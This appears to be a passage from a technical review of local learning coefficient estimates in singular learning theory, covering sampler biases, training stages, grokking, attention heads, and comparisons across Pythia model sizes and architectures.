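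The estimate can also fall when the weights are small but not exactly zero. If a normalization weight shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the curvature along any parameter that acts only through it falls by a factor of 10,000. Such parameters then add almost nothing to λ̂, although a quadratic direction among them still adds ½ to λ, so the model may have become simpler only at the sampler's scale.

The falls in λ are also hard to explain theoretically. Deep linear networks learn increasingly complex approximations of their target, and in the usual free-energy transition, a Bayesian learner moves to a solution with a lower loss but a higher λ. Lowering λ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full account of these stages is an open problem.

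The LLC estimate contains information that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue don't. In the regression model, these two measures of curvature showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, the LLC estimate kept rising while the curvature fell, and after step 120,000 both trends reversed.

### Single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. Their weight-refined LLC lets only one component's weights vary while the rest of the network stays frozen. Their data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different kind of text. The two refinements can be combined.

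Attention heads with similar functions had similar curves of the estimated local learning coefficient over training. A clustering algorithm that used only these curves grouped the heads in a way that matched a separate classification by behavior. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates tended to have memorized more "multigrams", sequences of tokens that often occur together, sometimes with gaps. Heads with lower estimates tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching. This supports reading the estimate as a rough description length for what a head does.

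The data-refined estimates gave a stronger test because Wang and colleagues could predict the results. Repeated names and syntax are common in code, so they expected estimates on code to be higher than on ordinary text for induction heads, and lower for heads specialized in multigrams that are rare in code. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text, but one had a much higher estimate than the other on code. When the researchers removed each head's output in turn, the examples harmed most by losing the head with the higher estimate tended to involve punctuation and other syntax.

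Wang and colleagues do not guarantee the size of their estimates, but they believe that a head with a higher estimate also has a higher λ. The soft-count formula shows how this can fail. Suppose head A has 10 directions with curvature 100 and head B has 1,000 directions with curvature 0.01, so the true values of λ are 5 for A and 500 for B. With nβ/γ = 0.2, the estimates are 4.8 for A and 1.0 for B, which is the wrong order. With nβ/γ = 10, they are 5.0 and 45, which is the right order. A ranking that stays the same over a wide range of nβ is therefore more trustworthy than one measured at a single setting.

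### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. It is a useful test of the local learning coefficient because the training loss is already low, so changes in the estimated coefficient can show differences between solutions that fit about equally well.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studied two-layer networks with squaring units that learned to add two numbers modulo 53. Over 100 random seeds, training accuracy saturated early while validation accuracy stayed low. The average LLC estimate then rose to a peak and declined as validation accuracy climbed. Total curvature followed nearly the same course until the end of this transition, so it would have signaled grokking equally well. Afterwards, the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau, while the curvature rose.

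The paper attributes the fall to a move from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. Its formulas don't predict this. For the network in the experiment, which has 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ between 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. These values aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated with the hidden weights frozen and the second with all the weights free to vary. The 80,896 is also a reference value for a typical solution, and a network that effectively uses fewer distinct units has a lower λ. It would have to use fewer than 344 units for its λ to fall below 27,136.

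Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks at once and estimated the LLC for the smallest, which had 405,000 parameters. Billa counted a task as learned when accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints. By this criterion, the model learned medium-difficulty addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication between steps 5,700 and 6,900. The LLC estimate peaked at around step 400 and then declined continuously, with no distinct event to signal that the model was learning these tasks. (In one figure caption, Billa instead describes the estimate as rising together with accuracy on modular arithmetic.) By contrast, the effective number of dimensions of the hidden states collapsed and recovered before the model learned each of these tasks.

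Billa suggests that the LLC estimate did poorly because it combines tasks at different stages of learning. Estimating the data-refined LLC separately on each task's data could test this.

LLC estimates can also fail to separate networks that have already grokked. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) trained 120 transformers of four widths on modular addition, and 101 of them grokked. LLC estimates from a calibrated sampler showed no trend with width, even with nine times as much sampling, although measures based on the networks' activations and gradients differed by many orders of magnitude. The lack of a trend might be correct, since networks of different widths could have solutions with a similar λ, but nobody knows the true values. The comparison is between widths, so it doesn't show whether the estimate can distinguish memorizing from generalizing solutions.

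Shirodkar and Narayanan also show that ranking networks correctly by λ can be an easy test. For 14 linear networks with known λ, the estimates of λ had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true values, while the hidden width times the rank of the target had one of 0.99.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

Most checkpoints are probably not minima of the population loss, so λ is undefined there. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an open problem why the estimator nonetheless gives stable values. For a loss with both slope and curvature, we can calculate what a perfect sampler would return. Let g be the gradient along a direction with curvature μ, and let s = nβμ + γ. The direction contributes

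½ nβμ/s − ((nβ)²g²/s)(1 − nβμ/(2s)).

The first term is the usual soft count, and the second is the effect of the slope. The last factor in the second term lies between ½ and 1, so a slope always lowers the estimate, and a large enough slope makes it negative.

The size of this effect depends on the gradient, which changes during training. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, close to the values Hoogland and colleagues report for the language model, a gradient of length 2 along nearly flat directions lowers the estimate by 19, and one of length 0.5 lowers it by 1.2. If the gradient's length shrank from 2 to 0.5 during a stage, the estimate would rise by 18 even if the curvature stayed the same.

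Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once γ was large enough. A larger γ stops the sampler from sliding downhill, but it doesn't necessarily make the slope's effect small relative to the estimate. When γ is much larger than nβμ in every direction, the estimate is about

(nβ/γ)(T/2 − nβ‖g‖²),

where T is the total curvature. Raising γ further shrinks both terms equally. Lowering nβ reduces the slope's share, but it also raises the loss tolerance. Recording the gradient at each checkpoint would make it possible to calculate this effect and compare it with the changes in the curve.

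The sampler can also move to a different solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates for a small network that stores several features in fewer dimensions. Some chains had dropped into a region with lower loss. A smaller step size reduced the problem but required more steps. For a set of known solutions, the step size was chosen separately for each group with similar loss. This helps with individual estimates, but the step size is then no longer the same for every checkpoint.

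A cleaner solution is to change the loss so that every checkpoint is a minimum. Furman and Lau did this for deep linear networks by using the network's own outputs at each checkpoint as the labels. Ji and colleagues did much the same with the predictions of Pythia-1B checkpoints. The estimate then measures the complexity of the function the network currently computes, without reference to the true distribution.

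The theoretical global learning coefficient of a 10-10-10 linear network is 37.5 for the zero function, 40 for rank 1, 42 for rank 2, 44 for rank 3, and 50 for ranks 9 and 10. If the network learns one rank at a time and stays near the minima with the lowest LLC, the coefficient of its current function should therefore rise with each new rank up to the ninth and stay the same at the tenth. Comparing the stages of the two transformers under both losses would show how many of the stage boundaries depend on the slope.

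### Biases that change during training

The sampler's error can change between checkpoints, even at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints, so they also tested their settings on some of those. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a similar check, which varied nβ and the step size on several runs and checkpoints to look for a range in which the estimate didn't depend on the step size. This helps to rule out step-size error, but it doesn't rule out a change in how many directions are steep enough to count at the chosen nβ and γ.

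Growth in the weights can cause such a change. Suppose a layer's output is normalized, so that doubling its weights doesn't change the function. Doubling them leaves λ unchanged but divides the curvature along these weights by four. A direction that added 0.25 to the estimate would then add only 0.1. Hoogland and colleagues plot the overall size of the weights next to their estimates, which helps reveal this problem. Measuring each weight relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, as Ji and colleagues did, would largely remove it.

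A smooth curve can still have these biases. Hoogland and colleagues used the same random noise and the same batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. This reduces random differences between checkpoints but can't remove an error that depends on the weights.

### Matches found afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues first drew the boundaries between stages and then searched for changes that coincided with them. With long stages and many possible measurements, some match is likely even if the boundaries are arbitrary. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the learning coefficient curve must be to count as a plateau.

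Repeating the training with other random seeds partly answers this concern. The language model went through LM1 to LM4 in all five runs, although LM5 split into two or more stages in three of them. The regression model had the same five stages in every run. The boundaries are therefore reproducible in this training setup, but that alone doesn't show that the estimate responds to the changes in the table. As with the Pythia estimates and quantization, the estimate and the changes could both simply follow the training schedule.

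The predictions about code are better evidence, because Wang and colleagues derived them from what the heads do. Researchers could test stage boundaries in a similar way by choosing the event and the measurement in advance, then changing the data or the learning rate so that the event happens earlier, later or not at all. If the boundary didn't move, the estimate would be tracking something other than the event.

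The grokking experiment has enough runs for a version of this test. The published curves average over 100 seeds, and two averages can line up even if the events don't coincide in individual runs. For each seed, one could compare the step at which the estimate peaks with the step at which validation accuracy rises. This would show whether networks that grok later also have later peaks.

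## Comparing model sizes and architectures

Comparing λ or λ̂ between networks of different sizes or designs needs more care than comparing two checkpoints from one training run, which share a parameter space, data and sampler settings. A difference in the exact coefficient λ has a precise meaning in terms of code length. The estimates λ̂ are harder to compare because the sampler measures distance in weight space, and moving the weights the same distance can ruin one network's performance while barely affecting another's.

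### Changes that leave λ the same

Suppose two networks have the same number of parameters, and a map φ turns each setting u of one network into a setting φ(u) of the other with the same loss. If φ and its inverse are both smooth near the solution, the two networks have the same λ there. Lau and colleagues prove this with the change-of-variables formula from calculus. Near u, the map stretches volumes by the factor |det Dφ(u)|, where Dφ is the matrix of first derivatives of φ. Since φ sends low-loss settings to low-loss settings, the volume for the other network is

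Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dφ(u)| du,

where the integral runs over the settings u with excess loss below ε. Close to the solution, the stretching factor stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so

c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

Multiplying the volume by a constant doesn't change the power of ε or of the logarithm, so λ and the multiplicity m stay the same. For example, the region where the loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε is a disc. Stretching the disc by a factor of 100 along one axis multiplies its area by 100 at every ε, but halving ε still halves the area, so λ is still 1.

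Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the local learning coefficient, but it can greatly change measures based on the Hessian.

Two other changes preserve λ. Adding a parameter that never affects the output multiplies V(ε) by a constant, which leaves the exponent λ unchanged. Replacing the loss with one that always lies between two fixed positive multiples of it also leaves λ unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether we measure loss in bits or nats, or per token or per context. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) use this fact to replace the KL divergence of an attention head with a squared error between two matrices, which is much easier to analyze.

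Making a network wider or deeper usually adds weights that interact with the old ones, which can change the exponent.

### Depth and width in linear networks

A single 10 × 10 linear layer and a stack of such layers can compute the same functions, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that their loss geometry is very different. For a target of rank 2, Aoyagi's formula gives the following global learning coefficients.

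| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ | λ/(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 300 | 39.5 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 400 | 38 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 800 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 36 | 0.045 |

λ falls as the parameter count grows, and stays at 36 from eight matrices onwards. Lau and colleagues saw the same downward trend in randomly drawn linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths from 100 to 2,000. Depth lowers λ because the part of the output that should be zero is a product of several matrices, all of which can be small at the minimum. The more small factors there are, the less precise each of them has to be.

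The saving depends on the target T. If T is invertible, λ is 50 at every depth, because no part of the output should be zero. If T is zero, λ falls from 50 with one matrix to 27.5 with ten or more. A deep linear network therefore favors low-rank maps, while a single layer has the same λ for every map.

Widening the network raises λ, whereas deepening it lowers λ, although both add parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, 10 inputs, 10 outputs and the same rank-2 target, λ is 18 with 2 hidden units, 29 with 5, 42 with 10 and 50 with 18. A network with 2 hidden units can only compute maps of rank 2 or less. A wider one can compute many more, so there are more maps for the data to rule out. Beyond 18 hidden units, λ stays at 50, because the output depends only on the 100 entries of the product matrix.

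### Normalization layers

LayerNorm, a standard part of many transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the activations then sum to zero. Adding the same number to every entry in a row of the next weight matrix W changes that row's output by that number times the sum of the activations, which is zero. If W has m rows, it therefore has m free directions.

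For a single linear layer with p inputs, m outputs and a squared loss, Chun proves that the mean subtraction in layer normalization lowers λ from mp/2 to m(p − 1)/2. More generally, if the activations span only s of the p dimensions, λ falls by m(p − s)/2, which is half a unit for each direction in which the weight matrix W can change without affecting the output. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, which puts the activations on a sphere. The sphere spans all p dimensions, so λ stays at mp/2.

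For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, LayerNorm lowers λ by 1,024. This is small relative to the total of about 2.1 million, but it is more than the typical LLC estimate for an entire Pythia model.

Whether a layer has a bias can also affect λ. If the layer's inputs come from a softmax, they sum to 1, so adding the same number to every entry in a row of W shifts that row's output by the same amount for every input. A bias can cancel this shift, and Chun proves that with a bias, λ again falls by m/2. Without one, λ doesn't change. Many LayerNorm implementations add a learned offset after normalizing, which can move the activations' hyperplane away from the origin. By the same argument, the next matrix then has free directions only if its layer has a bias.

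Chun conjectures that the same reduction applies to each normalized matrix in a deep network when all other weights are frozen, but proves it only for a single layer. The free directions still exist in a full network, so they lower the upper limit on λ by m/2 for each such matrix. A LayerNorm network and an RMSNorm network can therefore have different values of λ for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

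### What a difference in exact λ means

The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues lets us interpret these differences as differences in redundancy. Each architecture has its own version of the code, but we can compare their redundancies on the same data. For a rank-2 target and a million data points, the leading term of the redundancy is 997 bits for the single layer and 718 bits for the stack of eight. Both messages describe the same rank-2 map, so the 279-bit difference comes entirely from the codes.

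This comparison requires the same data and the same kind of loss, and both networks must be able to reproduce the true distribution. If one fits the data better, n times the difference in loss also contributes to the difference in description length. The bounded terms matter too, because they need not cancel between architectures and can easily exceed 279 bits.

Two language models with different vocabularies don't meet these conditions, because they split the same text into different data points. The Pythia models share their data and vocabulary, but the larger ones reach a lower loss, so they compute different functions from the smaller ones. Even with exact values of λ, comparing the 14M and 6.9B models would mean comparing two different functions under two different codes.

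### Weight scale and the sampler

The sampler's pull towards w* is equally strong for a change of 0.1 in any weight, however large the weight is. Estimates can therefore change when weights are rescaled, even if the function and λ stay the same. Take the model y = a·b·x with a true slope of 6, where the inputs and the noise have variance 1. The points a = b = 2.45 and a = 0.06, b = 100 give the same function, and λ is ½ at both. The loss has curvature a² + b² in one direction, which is 12 at the first point and 10,000 at the second. With the Pythia settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a perfect sampler would return 0.27 at the first point and 0.50 at the second.

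The step size at which plain SGLD diverges also depends on the weights. In this model, it is about 0.006 when a and b are equal and 0.000013 when b is 100. Preconditioning helps. Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their estimates stayed the same within the error bars. But they had set the preconditioner by hand to match the rescaling. For an ordinary network, a method would have to learn the right preconditioner.

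In principle, preconditioning changes only how fast the sampler moves, not the distribution it samples from, so even a perfect preconditioned sampler would still return 0.27 and 0.50 in the example.

Width creates a similar problem. With γ = 300, the pull alone gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.058. In a layer with k inputs of variance 1, this adds noise with a standard deviation of √(k/γ) to each output, or 0.65 for 128 inputs and 3.7 for 4,096. A γ that is mild for a narrow layer can therefore be destructive for a wide one.

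Depth can also change the estimate when λ is the same. The single 10 × 10 layer has λ = 50, and so does the 10-10-10 network at the minimum where B is the identity. If the two nonzero singular values of the target are both 1, a perfect sampler at the Pythia settings would return 4.5 for the single layer and 5.3 for the two-layer network. The difference disappears at nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1.

Seemingly harmless changes to a network before sampling can shift the estimate of λ. Urdshals and colleagues first folded the learned weights of Pythia's normalization layers into the matrices that follow them. This keeps the function the same, and λ too if none of the folded weights is zero, but it changes the size of the weights that the sampler perturbs.

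### Sampler settings across the Pythia models

Lau and colleagues recommend identical sampler settings for estimates being compared, but they found that each size class of linear networks needed its own settings. The sampler needs smaller steps to stay stable on larger networks, and therefore more of them. Urdshals and colleagues kept nβ and γ the same for all the Pythia models but cut the step size by a factor of more than 300, yet they used fewer steps for the largest models.

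| Pythia model | Step size | Steps per chain | Share of final variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 200 | 100% |
| 31M, 70M | 0.0003 | 200 | 100% |
| 160M, 410M | 0.0001 | 200 | 99.8% |
| 1B, 1.4B | 0.00003 | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 0.00001 | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 0.000003 | 100 | 9% |

The last column is calculated for plain SGLD, where the variance along a nearly flat direction after t steps of size η is a fraction 1 − exp(−ηγt) of its final value. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler, so the real fractions will differ, but nothing in the settings keeps them equal across model sizes. If they fall with size, the estimates for the largest models are too low by a larger factor than those for the smallest.

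Another problem is that nβ = 30 caps the estimates, so models with 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters get values of the same order whatever their true λ. Urdshals and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to compare checkpoints of a single model with fixed settings, and they hypothesize that temperature doesn't distort those comparisons.

Estimates made with different settings can sometimes still be compared. In the linear network tests, the step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ as the networks grew, yet the estimates followed the exact values at every size. The ratio nβ/γ was so high in these tests that most curved directions counted almost fully toward the estimate. At such a high ratio, small differences in resolution have little effect, as in the example with one and two 10 × 10 matrices.

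### One line or several

Urdshals and colleagues plot the critical quantization level n_q* against the estimated local learning coefficient for each Pythia model and fit a separate line to each curve. The fits have an R² of at least 0.98, so n_q* varies almost linearly with the estimate during the training of one model. But separate fits don't show whether the lines for different model sizes coincide, as they would if the estimate measured compressibility on a common scale.

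The paper's formula sets the bits per weight to (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of weights, so the same increase in λ should add about 500 times fewer bits per weight in the 6.9B model than in the 14M model. The models should therefore fall on a single line when we plot bits per weight against λ/d rather than against λ.

The estimates are unlikely to line up that way either. They are all of similar size, so λ̂/d is hundreds of times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. But if we extrapolate the two quantization scaling laws described earlier, a model 500 times larger and trained on the same data would need only about one bit less per weight.

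A direct test would be to fit the relationship between λ̂ and n_q* on all the model sizes except one, then predict n_q* for the remaining size. λ̂ helps compare sizes only if this prediction is more accurate than one based on parameter count and training step alone.

### Possible corrections

The simplest correction for model size is to divide λ by d/2 or by d. This is appropriate for the exact λ when the question is about bits per weight, because λ/d appears in the formula. As a measure of complexity, however, the ratio exaggerates differences in size. In the table of linear networks, λ falls by only 14% between two matrices and sixteen, while λ/(d/2) falls by 89%. For Pythia, an estimate of 300 would be 0.004% of the d/2 baseline for the 14M model and 0.000009% for the 6.9B model, entirely because of the difference in parameter count.

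Another option is to tune nβ for each model until the sampled networks are worse than the trained one by the same average loss, for example 0.05 nats. This puts all the estimates at the same loss tolerance and avoids sampling broken networks. But a model with λ = 100 then needs nβ = 2,000, while one with λ = 1,000 needs 20,000. If γ stays fixed, the estimate for the second model includes directions that are ten times flatter. Raising γ tenfold for that model makes the curvature thresholds equal, but its weights can then move only about a third as far.

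One can also measure each weight in units of its matrix's typical weight, as Ji and colleagues did. In the a·b·x example, this makes the curvature 72 at both settings, so a perfect sampler with nβ/γ = 0.1 returns 0.44 at both. These units also help when comparing models of different widths. If a layer's weights move independently by 10% of their typical size, the layer's output moves by roughly 10% of its own typical size, whether it has 128 inputs or 4,096.

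These units depend on the average over a whole matrix, so they don't undo a rescaling of a single hidden unit. If training has shrunk a matrix almost to zero, the sampler will barely move its weights, and the matrix will add little to the estimate even if larger changes to it would affect the loss. Changing the units doesn't raise nβ, so the ceiling on the estimates remains.

The last approach is to calculate part of λ from the architecture's symmetries. An attention head multiplies its inputs by a query matrix A and a key matrix B, and its attention pattern depends only on the product ABᵀ. We can therefore insert any invertible k × k matrix between them, along with its inverse, where k is the head size. Varadarajan and colleagues prove that for an embedding of size p and a product of rank k, the exact coefficient of these two matrices is

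λ = (2pk − k²)/2,

instead of the baseline pk. For a head of the size used in Pythia-1B (p = 2,048 and k = 256), the symmetry lowers λ from 524,288 to 491,520.

How much the symmetry lowers λ can differ between architectures with the same number of parameters. Eight heads of size 256 and 32 heads of size 64 have equally many query and key weights, but the symmetry lowers λ by 262,144 with the larger heads and by 65,536 with the smaller ones.

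The formula gives a better baseline, but we shouldn't subtract k²/2 from a sampled estimate, because flat directions already contribute zero to it. The formula also covers only symmetries that form a continuous family. Swapping two hidden units, for example, gives a separate copy of the solution rather than a flat direction, so it doesn't change λ.

The formula can also miss some of the degeneracy. With p = k = 10, the two matrices are mathematically equivalent to the 10-10-10 linear network, and the formula gives 50. If the product has rank 2, the lowest λ is 42, and counting symmetries cannot account for the difference of 8.

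The proof assumes that every change to the product ABᵀ changes the attention pattern for some input. Varadarajan and colleagues warn that this depends on the data and the earlier layers, so one has to check it for each network. It fails, for example, if the entries of each input vector to the head always sum to zero, as they do after LayerNorm without a learned offset. If the assumption fails in no other way, p − 1 replaces p in the formula, which lowers λ by another k.

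Linear networks of different depths would be a good test of any of these corrections. Their exact coefficients fall as their parameter counts rise, so a method that only tracks parameter count would rank the networks in the wrong order.
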